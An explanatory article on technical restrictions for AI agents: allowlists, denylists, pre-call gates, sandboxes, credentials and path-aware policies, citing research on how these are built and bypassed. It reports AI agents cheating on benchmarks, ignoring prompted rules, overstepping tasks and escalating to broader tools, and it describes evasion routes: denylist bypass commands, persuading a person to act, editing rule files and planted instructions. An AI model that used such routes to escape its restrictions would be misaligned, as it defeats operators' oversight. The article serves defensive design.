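# Technical restrictions on what AI agents may do: what they guarantee, how they are verified and standardised, and who can remove them

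## What it means to restrict an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and that acts by calling tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can send an email, pay an invoice, edit a file or run a command on a computer. An action restriction is any technical measure that stops an agent from carrying out certain actions, even if the model proposes them. Some restrictions are lists of what the agent may do (allowlists) or may not do (denylists). Others are checks that run before each action, or closed environments from which the agent can reach only certain files and network addresses.

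Agents need restrictions because they choose their own steps. Ordinary payment software follows steps set by its programmers and stops when an input doesn't fit them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company may well permit both the vendor and the amount, but nobody gave the agent the job of entering into a contract. A human clerk would probably have stopped to ask.

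### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it cannot send anything anywhere. The acting is the work of the harness, the software around the model. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: standing instructions from the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent), descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, and the record of what has happened so far.
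2. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and states its arguments.
3. The harness extracts the name and the arguments and runs the matching code.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model answers without asking for a tool.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of a tool's inputs and, after the tool runs, the result, but not the tool's code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message.

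Action restrictions are possible because, between the second step and the third, the action exists as text and has not yet happened. However, nothing checks the action at that point by default. The ready-made loop in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* runs each tool when the model calls it, so developers who want human approval or conditional execution have to write the loop themselves. When an agent uses Anthropic's own web search or code execution, Anthropic's servers run the call and usually report it to the operator's application only after it has finished. A check in the operator's own software is then too late to stop a particular search, although the operator can leave the tool switched off.

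### An assistant with three rules

A small example makes the differences between restrictions easier to see. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a mathematical study of what checks on agents can achieve, uses an assistant with two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`, and three rules:

- P1: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- P2: never let the transfers to any one recipient add up to more than a fixed cap in one day.
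- P3: after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

The rules look alike on paper, yet a program needs quite different things to enforce them. P2 needs memory and arithmetic. Write *k* for the recipient, *w* for the day, *v* for the proposed amount and *c* for the cap; the check keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and lets the transfer through only if

spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*.

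If the daily cap is $500 and the agent has already sent a plumber $300 today, the check allows a further $150 but blocks a further $250. The check must get the date from a trusted clock, because if the model supplied the date, it could change which day's total applies.

Checking P3 requires a single fact, whether the user has revoked access, and a reliable way to get that fact to the checker. P1 is harder because only half of it is a lookup in the approved list. The other half is deciding whether a text contains personal data, which depends on what the text means. A home address is much easier to spot than a remark from which the reader could work out which colleague is ill. Ray distinguishes P2 and P3, which a program can check exactly, from P1, which depends on a judge, a classifier or model that will sometimes be wrong.

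### Why an instruction in the prompt does not count

An operator can put these rules in any of five places: the prompt, the harness, the operating system and network, the credentials, or the service that receives the action. Using the prompt takes the least work. The operator types the three rules into the standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, and the model reads them on every pass.

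This often works. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that stricter instructions cut cheating on the coding benchmark *ImpossibleBench* from over 85% to as low as 1%. That reduction is worth having, but even at 1%, the best case, an agent would cheat on about ten of every thousand such tasks, and nothing would stop it.

Other results are much worse. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested models with a regulation stated in the system prompt, using three phrasings and four levels of stated enforcement. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, and no model complied under every condition. Stating a penalty could even reduce compliance, which the paper attributes to the penalty turning a prohibition into a cost-benefit calculation.

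The reason lies in the first step of the loop. Microsoft pointed out in June 2026, when it introduced a specification for agent controls, that an instruction in the prompt sits in the same stream as the user's words, retrieved documents, tool results and possibly text from an attacker. The model weighs all of it together when it produces the next call. A prompt also has no built-in way to separate orders from advice. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a mild case in which a model works out a sum itself although its instructions require the calculator tool. If the sum is right, the disobedience can look sensible, and the operator has no clear way to tell the model which instructions it must always follow.

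*Designing for Doubt* (2026) rightly concludes that instructions are enough for many routine, low-stakes jobs but inadequate as the only mechanism where mistakes are serious. It proposes moving enforcement out of the context and into software that runs whatever the conversation contains, and argues that nobody can get past such a check by manipulating the agent's context. That is correct for a fixed rule such as P2 but overstated for P1, where the check has to consult a judge that reads text and can also be misled by it.

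An instruction is a request to the model, so it does not count here as an action restriction. A restriction blocks a forbidden call even if the model proposes it. Training a model to refuse something is not a restriction either, because it only makes the model less likely to propose the call. Codex uses both an instruction and a restriction. Its sandbox enforces limits on which files and network addresses a command can reach, and Bolin explains that the harness also inserts a message describing the sandbox. Without the message, the limits would still hold, though the agent would presumably waste time running into them. If the operator removed the limits but kept the message, the model would still read about the limits, but nothing would enforce them.

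### Where a restriction can sit

The harness is the first place where the rules can be enforced. A component called a gate can check each tool call against the policy, the full set of rules, before the call runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. The program enforces its permission rules, and Anthropic tells users that instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. Microsoft's specification lists eight points in the loop where a check could run, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown. The point just before a tool call matters most for restricting actions, because the check then receives the tool's name, its arguments and any session history the harness passes on. Microsoft's demonstration is an email agent whose policy blocks emails to anyone outside the company.

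Because the harness has access to that history, it is the natural place to enforce P1 and a workable place to enforce P2. However, a gate covers only the calls that pass through it. If the assistant also has a command line, and a program started from it can contact a mail server directly, checking `send_email` does little to control what email the assistant sends. OpenAI warns about this combination of a shell and unrestricted network access.

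The operating system and the network can close that route. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe this layer as limits that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. A sandbox could let the assistant reach only the mail service and the bank. But an email with personal data goes to the same server as one without it, so no list of permitted addresses can express P1. A sandbox may also not cover every tool. In Codex, according to Bolin, it applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

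Credentials, the keys and tokens the assistant uses to prove to other systems that it may act, are another way to restrict it. If the assistant's only token permits reading mail but not sending it, the assistant cannot send mail from the account by any route that depends on that token, whatever happens in the harness. OpenAI recommends tokens that expire quickly and are limited to a single task. However, a token cannot take account of circumstances. In Microsoft's example, a token for the chat service Slack is harmless when the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the same agent has read a confidential document, and the check on the token gives the same result in both cases.

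P3 is mostly a rule about credentials, but stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations, as OpenAI stresses. Ending the task may leave a token valid in another service, and cancelling the token does not halt work already under way. A user who presses "revoke" and expects all of the agent's activity to stop needs both operations.

The last place where a restriction can be applied is the service that carries out the action, in this case the bank. OpenAI advises putting a control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and P2 shows why. A cap set on the account at the bank applies to every transfer out of it, including those from a second agent or a misconfigured harness, whereas a cap in the harness applies only to that harness. But the bank receives a payee and an amount and nothing about the task, so it would process the invoice agent's subscription renewal.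 The three rules therefore end up in different places. P2 is strongest at the bank, P3 needs the credentials and the harness together, and P1 needs a gate that receives the text of the email.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that computer security still uses, and two of them underlie nearly every restriction on agents. Least privilege means that each program and each user should operate with only the powers the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, with no way around the check. This second principle bears directly on P3, because it requires a system that stores an earlier approval to save time to update that record when somebody withdraws the permission.

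Least privilege requires someone to say in advance what a job needs, which is harder for an agent than for the programs of 1975. A payroll program's needs can be read from its specification, but it is hard to know whether an assistant told to "sort out the plumber" will need to send one email, or send four, make a transfer and look through last year's invoices. Operators tend to have to choose between granting too much access and constantly interrupting the user.

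*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, applied the idea to agents built on language models, calling it constraining the action space. It proposed that people approve the most consequential decisions, such as a large irreversible payment, and that some actions, such as controlling weapons, be impossible for an agent altogether. It also suggested that agents time out until a human reauthorises them. The model's developer, the company deploying it or the user could set the limits. In one scenario, an agent sent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake buys a plane ticket to Japan. The paper observes that even the airline, as the service receiving the agent's request, could have prevented this by requiring a human's consent to the purchase.

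Shavit and colleagues acknowledged in the white paper that the hard-coded restrictions they proposed might work less well as agents became more capable, because an agent could get someone else to carry out a forbidden action, for instance by sending a permitted email that persuades them to do it. In the running example, an assistant that has reached the cap in P2 could write to the user's accountant and ask for the transfer without making a forbidden tool call. Shavit and colleagues suggested limiting the problem by tightly controlling the agent's channels to the outside world, but doubted that the sandboxes of the time could contain a highly capable agent. They left open how a company should test that an agent keeps to its limits.

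A reader who is told that an assistant is "restricted" still needs to know what the restriction guarantees, who can check it, and who can remove it. A cap at the bank can hold for every transfer from the account, while a judge that screens messages for personal data will let through some that it should block. The operator can read its own configuration, but the people whose data pass through the assistant generally cannot, and they may have only the operator's word. The operator can remove the restriction by changing the settings. An attacker who gains control of the harness can also remove it, and perhaps so can the agent itself, if its tools allow it to edit the file that contains the rules.

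## Lists of permitted and forbidden actions

The simplest policy a gate can apply is a list. Each entry describes a set of tool calls and specifies whether to run them, refuse them, or ask a person to decide. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode read these lists from settings files. An operator can write a list in a few minutes, but working out what it permits takes much longer.

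### How an entry is written

The shortest entry is the name of a tool. If the assistant's allowlist contains `send_email`, the assistant may send any text to anyone. *ToolFence* (2026), a design for a stricter gate, shows the same problem in a payment tool, `send_money(recipient, amount)`. Once the tool's name is on the list, the model can supply any recipient.

More detailed entries therefore limit a tool's arguments too. According to *Permissions*, the manual page for Docker's agent software, an entry can name a tool, an argument and a pattern. For example, `edit_file:path=/home/user/safe/*` covers only edits in one folder, with the asterisk standing for any text. An entry can also include several conditions, all of which must hold.

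Argument limits work well where the acceptable values form a short and fairly stable set. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compiles its permitted values from earlier harmless runs, and covers recipients, accounts, credentials, file references and product identifiers. It leaves out message bodies and other free text, which change with every call and so would make a list useless. ToolFence can also limit where a value comes from. For example, an operator could require that the account number in a payment come from the supplier database, not an email.

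Some rules, including P3, the rule about revoked access, depend on circumstances outside the call, such as the time of day, whether a person has approved the task, or what the agent did earlier. The entries in Docker's and Claude Code's lists match names and arguments, so to enforce such a rule, an operator adds a hook, which is their own small program that runs before the call.

An entry can also determine whether the model's context includes a tool's description. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule that blocks a whole tool removes its description from the context. A rule that blocks only some uses leaves the description in place and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them.

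### The action nobody foresaw

Suppose the bank adds a new tool, `schedule_transfer`, a month after the operator wrote the list. An allowlist that names `send_email` and `transfer` blocks the new tool until somebody adds it. A denylist lets the new tool run because it names only the tools the operator considered dangerous when writing the list.

An allowlist permits only the calls it contains, and a denylist permits only the calls it doesn't contain. An entry missing from an allowlist causes a false block, where a legitimate call is refused, while an entry missing from a denylist causes a miss, where a call that should be refused is permitted. A false block stops somebody's work, so the operator probably hears about it the same day, but a miss can go unnoticed for as long as nothing visibly goes wrong. For this reason, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 that access be based on permission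 rather than exclusion, a principle they called "fail-safe defaults".

Most products mix the two kinds of list and add a default for calls that match neither. Docker's software labels each unmatched call safe, destructive or unknown, and one of four modes decides what follows:

- `strict` asks about every call.
- `balanced` runs the safe ones and asks about the rest.
- `restricted` runs the safe ones and refuses the rest without asking.
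- `autonomous` runs them all.

The same list is therefore close to an allowlist under `restricted` and a denylist under `autonomous`. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes two similar modes in Claude Code, one that refuses every tool use that wasn't approved in advance and another that skips nearly all permission prompts. Anyone who inspects an operator's list also needs to see the mode, since the list alone doesn't determine what happens to `schedule_transfer`.

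### Which entry wins

A call can match several entries at once, so the entries need to be checked in a set order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the common arrangement, called an approval gate, which checks the forbidden actions first, then the permitted ones, and sends any call that matches neither to a person. Docker's software follows the same order, but its modes determine which of the unmatched calls reach a person.

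Claude Code checks refusals before permissions, so a narrow permission cannot make an exception to a broad refusal. In Anthropic's example, an operator refuses every command beginning with `aws`, the tool for managing Amazon's cloud, but permits the harmless `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files. Claude Code still blocks `aws s3 ls`. To allow only that command, the operator has to remove the broad refusal, permit the command, and rely on a default that refuses the rest.

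The order of the remaining steps varies between products. Claude Code checks its "ask" entries before its permissions, while Docker's software does the reverse. If an operator permits all `git` commands but wants to confirm `git push`, which publishes code, Claude Code waits for a person to approve the push. Docker's software runs it without asking, so Docker tells operators to narrow the permission instead. Someone who copied the entries from Claude Code to Docker's software would lose the confirmation without any error message. Anthropic's kit for building agents has six steps, in this order: hooks, refusals, "ask" entries, the mode, permissions and the operator's own approval function. A mode that skips prompts can therefore make the list of permissions irrelevant while the refusals still apply.

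The protection an "ask" outcome provides depends on the person who answers. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, cite a figure from Anthropic that users approve 93% of requests to run a command, and conclude that asking is not far from allowing. The figure doesn't prove that users are careless, since they would also approve most requests from a well-behaved agent. But approving about thirteen requests for each one refused makes it harder to stay alert.

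### Sorting tools into read, write and delete

Writing argument limits for every tool takes a lot of work, and some products classify tools by their effect instead. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature that does this on its software development platform. Read tools only retrieve or display information, write tools create or modify something, and delete tools remove something. An administrator can set any tool to run silently, wait for approval or be unavailable. Rules for a group of projects apply to every project in the group, and a project can tighten them but not loosen them. If the service that looks up the rules keeps returning errors, the agent gets no tools.

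By default, GitLab lets reads run without approval but requires it for both writes and deletions, so the distinction between write and delete has no effect until an administrator changes the defaults. GitLab also states that a tool with no rule at any level runs without approval, which is hard to reconcile with a default of asking before writes. It is therefore safer for administrators to set a rule for every tool.

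Categories are easy to maintain, because a new tool needs only a label, but they are too coarse for the assistant's rules. `send_email` and `transfer` are both write tools, so every email and payment would prompt the user, whatever the recipient or amount. The categories also don't reflect how much harm an action can do. Nobody can recall a sent email, even though sending it deletes nothing, while a deleted file may be recoverable from a backup. Huang and Zhou suggest classifying actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do, but add that a very fine classification becomes a burden to maintain.

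The labels can come from the outside servers that supply the tools. The Model Context Protocol, a common format for offering tools to agents, lets a server attach hints about a tool's effect, and Docker's software treats a tool as safe if its hint marks it read-only. A wrong hint would therefore lead to a wrong permission. ToolFence addresses this with two catalogues. The agent reads one that may contain third-party descriptions, and the gate uses a reviewed one that fixes each tool's identity, parameters and class of effect. Hints might also help the model choose a less powerful tool, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use them.

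### The assistant's rules as list entries

An operator could try to write P1 (the rule about personal data) and P2 (the daily cap of $500 per recipient) in at least two ways each.

| Rule | Entry | What it captures | What it misses | What it stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Permit `send_email` to approved recipients only | All email to anyone else through this tool | Email that leaves by another tool | Harmless email to anyone off the list |
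| P1 | Permit `send_email`, but refuse bodies that contain listed phrases | Texts that use those phrases | Personal data in any other wording | Harmless texts that use a phrase, and permitted ones to approved recipients |
| P2 | Permit `transfer` up to $500 | Any single transfer above the cap | Two transfers of $300 to one person on one day | Nothing |
| P2 | Permit `transfer` up to $50 | Any single transfer above $50 | An eleventh transfer of $50 | A single plumber's bill of $300 |

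For P1, the list of permitted recipients works better than the phrase list, because a list can specify addresses but not meanings. However, it is stricter than the operator wanted, since the assistant could no longer write to a new plumber to ask whether Tuesday suits. The phrase list would allow that message, but it would also allow a remark that reveals which colleague is ill.

P2 fails for a different reason. A list entry applies to only one call and keeps no running total. Lowering the limit on each transfer doesn't fix this, since enough small transfers will still add up to more than any cap, and a lower limit also blocks ordinary bills. To track the total, an operator needs a program with memory rather than a list.

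### Why a list of tools is not a list of actions

The entries above rely on `send_email` sending email and on no other tool doing so. Many agents, however, have a command line, a tool that takes any text and runs it as a command. Listing `shell` gives almost no information about what will happen, so operators write entries for individual commands. These entries match a command's text, but the operator cares about its effect, and indefinitely many different commands can have the same effect.

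Chen and Lin tested whether denylists fully block the operations they target. They collected 1,709 denylists from public code repositories that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, and looked at seven file operations, such as reading, copying and deleting. A language model proposed commands that might perform each operation, and a program ran every command in a sandbox to check whether it did. They counted a list as incomplete for an operation if it blocked one command that performed the operation but allowed another. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it were incomplete. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so an attacker could run it as easily as a defender.

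Adding the missing commands is impractical. To block the reading of a file completely, a list needed an average of 217 more commands on one standard Linux installation, and any new program might add to that number. The commands that got past a list were more often ones whose short public help page mentions the operation, so list writers had not mainly overlooked obscure abilities. Some of the gaps are probably deliberate. Commands with several uses got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for commands with a single use, and Chen and Lin infer that list writers leave the multi-use commands off because people need them for ordinary work. Anthropic's built-in Claude Code list of commands that can run arbitrary programs also omitted at least one that every common Linux system includes.

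The percentages should be read with some caution, because Chen and Lin inferred each author's intention from the commands on the list. Someone who blocks the usual deletion command may only want to catch an agent's most likely mistake, and the entry does that. Anthropic says its own command rules cover the form of a command that the model usually produces and are not a security boundary around the program. A denylist of commands therefore has some value against accidents, but very little against an attacker who can choose the wording of the command.

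Allowlists of commands have the same mismatch, though less severely. Permitting one exact command is fairly safe, but permitting a command that launches other programs also permits whatever it launches. Anthropic advises operators to write a separate entry for each combination they want. Similarly, a Claude Code rule that denies access to a file covers the built-in file tools and the file commands that the software recognises, but not a script that opens the file directly.

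Operators can avoid much of this by withholding the command line and supplying narrow tools, each with one effect and arguments that can be checked against a list. The assistant with two tools doesn't need a command line, but a coding agent can hardly work without one. For a coding agent, the dependable limits are those the operating system sets on files and network connections, which apply however the command is written.

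### Permitted steps, forbidden sequences

Even a perfect list of single actions cannot block a forbidden combination of permitted ones. For example, an agent that is allowed to read the customer database and send email can email the database to a stranger.

Reviewing combinations of tools by hand soon becomes impractical. With 20 tools there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different tools, and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need under two hours for the single tools and 570 hours for the triples. These counts ignore the arguments passed to each tool. They also leave out sequences that repeat a tool, including the simplest breach of P2, which is one transfer followed by another.

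Most pairs of tools are harmless, and a reviewer can save time by sorting tools according to what they make possible. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) automated this for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The study took 651 skills that had each passed inspection and checked all 211,575 possible pairs for ten dangerous combinations of abilities. It flagged 47,075 pairs, about 22%. A flag meant that the abilities were present together, not that anyone had shown an attack, so the real danger is smaller by an unknown amount. But in behavioural tests, *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found that the rate of harmful outcomes rose from between 0% and 1.4% when agents used skills alone to an average of 33.6% when they combined them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that showing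 each agent in a group to be safe, even if possible, would not establish that the group is safe.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, draw a general lesson from cases like the database email. What an organisation wants to forbid, they argue, is usually a path, meaning the whole sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. They write a policy as a function

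π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where *A* is the agent, *P* the path so far, *s*\* the proposed next step, and Σ a record shared among all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the step would break the rule. A list of permitted tools is then a special case that looks only at the agent and the type of the proposed step, returning 0 if the type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. It ignores *P*, so it gives the same answer whether or not the agent has just read the customer database.

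A policy that uses the path can be quite simple. One of their examples gives each piece of data a sensitivity level from 0 to 4 and records the highest level the agent has accessed. An agent that has opened a level-3 file scores 3/4 = 0.75 whenever it tries to send something outside, and the organisation decides at what score to stop it or ask a person. The shared record matters when two agents are involved. In a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders, an adviser's agent that has seen deal data might hand a task to a trader's agent, and neither agent's own history would contain a violation.

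The reasoning is sound, but it describes the weakest form of list. Entries that limit an action's arguments do check the proposed step, so they can block an email to an unknown address whatever came before it. They still cannot make the decision depend on earlier steps. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and all three are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that builds an engine for such policies. They concede that the engine's scores express severity and that nobody has yet calibrated them as probabilities.

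*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) provides evidence that rules that take earlier actions into account can catch forbidden sequences. In its example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads it again with the same command. No list of commands can permit the first upload and refuse the second. The paper's gate can do so because it marks the inventory as sensitive and transfers the mark to every copy. On two sets of coding tasks, the gate stopped every attack whose steps it could trace, with false blocks in 2.3% of harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other. This result excludes attacks that passed through untraced systems, such as databases, or that depended purely on meaning.

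*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared guards with and without memory on an agent that shared calendar details. The user had consented to a limited total disclosure, which the agent exceeded in 22 of 60 runs without a guard. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 runs, which is no measurable improvement. With a guard that added up the disclosures, it never exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. A second model never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the size of the benefit depends on the agent.

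The same study describes a leak that memory doesn't prevent. A scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers ten o'clock when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and eleven o'clock when the busy slot is a confidential job interview. Both offers are truthful and permitted, and only the difference between them reveals why the user is busy. Pandey and colleagues prove that a guard cannot detect this leak by watching one run at a time if it never raises a false alarm, so detecting it without false alarms requires comparing runs.

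### The cost of a tight list

An operator could prevent every forbidden sequence with a gate that blocks all tasks, but the agent would then do no work. Kaptein and colleagues include this case in their framework to show why counting violations is not enough. The practical question is how much useful work a tight list prevents.

A permission list may reduce task completion very little if its author knows exactly what the task requires. *OverAct* (2026), which studied agents that do more than the user requested, found that permission lists substantially reduced the excess while task completion held steady. Extra calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of unnecessary tools on the list, so adding tools just in case is likely to lead to more of them. However, those lists relied on knowing the right tools in advance, and the study notes that operators rarely do.

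Forbidding actions that turn out to be necessary can seriously disrupt an agent's work. *SkillScope* (2026) compared two ways of restricting skills that could do more than their jobs required. Deleting the excessive actions substantially harmed legitimate work, while allowing them only when the current task called for them preserved completion in all 249 tasks. This favours lists that change with the task over one permanent list, but such lists need an additional component to determine what the task calls for.

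Blocking a tool call can also change what an agent does next. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that after a tool failed, many agents quickly switched to broader, more powerful tools even though a less powerful one would have been enough. Models may well treat a blocked call like a failed one. If so, tightly restricting one tool sends the agent towards the least restricted tool, which in many set-ups is the command line.

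People respond to a tight list by loosening it. *Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post by a Claude Code user, recommends a configuration that permits every shell command. It acknowledges that this includes deployments to live systems, which the author avoids by habit rather than by rule. One post doesn't establish how common this is, but the products make it easy. In Claude Code, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" when approving a command can permanently permit it for the whole repository. Docker's confirmation prompt lets the user switch the session to `autonomous` by pressing one key. A user who is repeatedly interrupted can thus undo most of a careful list without opening the file that contains it.

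Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and checking the record against typical tasks before enforcing the policy. The operator can then find false blocks while they are still harmless, and correct individual policy entries before users look for the setting that turns off permission prompts.

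## Checking each tool call before it runs

Enforcing P2, the daily cap on transfers to one recipient, requires a program rather than a list. Operators put the program in the gate, where it runs each time the model proposes a tool call. The program can look up facts, do arithmetic and take earlier calls into account.

### One transfer, step by step

In the earlier example, the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent a plumber $300 today. A second invoice arrives, and the model proposes a transfer of $250. The gate deals with it in five steps:

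1. The harness passes the call to the gate instead of the bank.
2. The gate collects the facts that P2 needs: the date from a trusted clock, the cap from the operator's settings, and the total already sent to this plumber today from the bank's ledger.
3. The gate evaluates the rule. 300 + 250 = 550, which is more than 500, so the transfer would break P2.
4. The gate returns a verdict. It can allow a call, refuse it, alter it so that it complies, or escalate it to a person. Here it refuses.
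5. The harness gives the model the refusal in place of a tool result, ideally with the reason, and the loop continues.

The second step is easy to get wrong because many statements in the conversation look like facts. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on a simulated airline's customer service. In one task, the customer gives a false time in order to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Agents with a gate that read the booking record handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without it did so in at most one in 16. Repeating the policy in the prompt would probably not have helped, because the agent knew the policy but was wrong about the booking.

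*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanGuard, a gate that applies the same principle to consent. If a document in the agent's context says that the customer has already agreed, LeanGuard ignores the statement and checks its own records for a confirmation.

For the third step, LeanGuard combines three kinds of rule. A permit makes a class of action available, a requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition blocks the action outright:

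allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no error occurred).

In the example, the permit could cover payments to the user's suppliers, P2 would be a requirement, and P3, the rule about revoked access, could be a prohibition. Even a broad permit cannot override the cap.

### Late and missing facts

Suppose the model proposes $150 for the plumber and then, before the bank has confirmed the payment, another $150. If the gate counts only completed transfers, it computes 300 + 150 = 450 both times and allows both, so the plumber receives $600 that day. LeanGuard prevents this by recording a reservation before the tool runs, so the first $150 counts from the moment the gate allows it. If the bank never responds, the reservation stays in place and the harness does not retry the payment automatically. The drawback is that a failed payment can keep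 using up part of the cap.

The ledger might also be unreachable. A gate that fails closed refuses the call when it cannot get the facts, and a gate that fails open lets the call proceed. LeanGuard fails closed. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open so that a bug would not block legitimate work. That is reasonable in an experiment, but on a payment tool any fault in the check would also remove the cap.

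A rule about something that must not have happened can keep a gate from failing closed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate whose rules are written in Datalog, a database query language that treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If an operator writes P3 as "refuse if the user has revoked access" and the notice of revocation gets lost, FORGE finds no revocation and doesn't refuse the call. "Allow only if access is current" is safer because a missing fact then leads to a refusal, provided the operator has also set FORGE to refuse calls that no rule allows. LeanGuard instead separates "false" from "could not be evaluated" and refuses in the second case.

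### After a refusal

Agents that receive a bare refusal often try the same call again. Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals with refusals that named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Across five models, the explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5% (34 actions) to 9.1% (48 actions). Some of the refused actions had no permitted version, so the agent could not have completed all of them. Reddy and colleagues describe a task in which the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

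A checker could also correct a refused call itself, so that the model would not have to find the fix. LeanGuard includes a search for a nearby call that the policy permits. If 60 units of a 100-unit budget have been spent and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded refusals. It found a permitted edit for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by an argument's value, typically in two milliseconds, and 64 of those edits redirected a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the edits, so the effect on their work is unknown.

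A refund is a good candidate for alteration because it has one obviously correct destination. The plumber's bill is a worse candidate because changing the transfer to $200 would satisfy P2 but leave the bill $50 short, and the gate can't determine whether the plumber would accept partial payment. FORGE can make a more modest alteration by adding a credential to an outgoing web request after approving it, so the agent doesn't need to hold the key.

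### Rules about a single call

Gates differ mainly in what information their rules can use. The simplest rules look at the proposed call and the current state of the data. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. One of its examples is a financial transaction above a set amount, which the user has to confirm. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates as short Python functions of the form

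*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

Such a function needs no memory of its own if a database holds the history. It can check P2 if the bank's ledger lists today's transfers, and P3 if the user's account has a field for revoked access. The operator has to trust that the database is correct and that every call reaches the gate.

Rules about the agent's own conduct are harder to check, because business databases seldom record what an agent has read. For example, one of the airline gates blocks changes to any record the agent hasn't read in the current session, so it needs a history of the session.

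### Rules about history and the origin of data

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which is built to enforce rules about the sequence of tool calls. For example, a shop might require its agent to identify a customer before opening an order. In Agent-C's language, this rule allows a call to fetch an order's details only if an earlier call looked up the user, the lookup succeeded, and the user it returned owns the order. Without the last condition, customers could identify themselves correctly and then ask about somebody else's order.

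Agent-C keeps a record of every call with its inputs and results. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, to check the record against the rules. The call is a violation if no continuation could satisfy the rules. With models whose internals are accessible, Agent-C runs this check while the model is still writing the call, and can have it rewrite just the tool's name or a single argument. Commercial providers don't expose enough of the model for that, so Agent-C requests the whole call again. After a set number of failures, it returns an error.

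FORGE also tracks where information came from. It stores every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later one that may depend on it. A policy can then follow the arrows backwards from a proposed action. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a vendor's document containing planted instructions, opens a confidential file, and tries to email someone outside the company. Their rule blocks an external email if it depends on both an untrusted source and a sensitive one. The agent can still email a summary of the vendor's document, because that depends only on the untrusted source. The arrows also run between agents, so the rule still blocks the email if the text passes through another agent first.

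This offers a partial substitute for P1, the rule about emailing personal data. Instead of deciding whether a text contains personal data, the gate could check whether the text depends on the personnel folder, a question a program can answer exactly. But this check matches the original rule only loosely. FORGE cannot determine which parts of its context the model used, so it treats each message as depending on everything the model had read. Once the assistant has opened the personnel folder, even an email asking a new plumber about Tuesday would count as depending on it. Yet a colleague's diagnosis that the user typed into the chat would pass, unless the operator had marked the chat as sensitive too.

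Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee requires every relevant action to pass through the gate and the recorded events and arrows to be accurate. An extra arrow causes FORGE to block an action it should allow, and a missing arrow can cause it to allow one it should block. FORGE covers the tool calls of several agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries, but it does not cover raw network connections that a program opens itself.

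### Rules that depend on a judge

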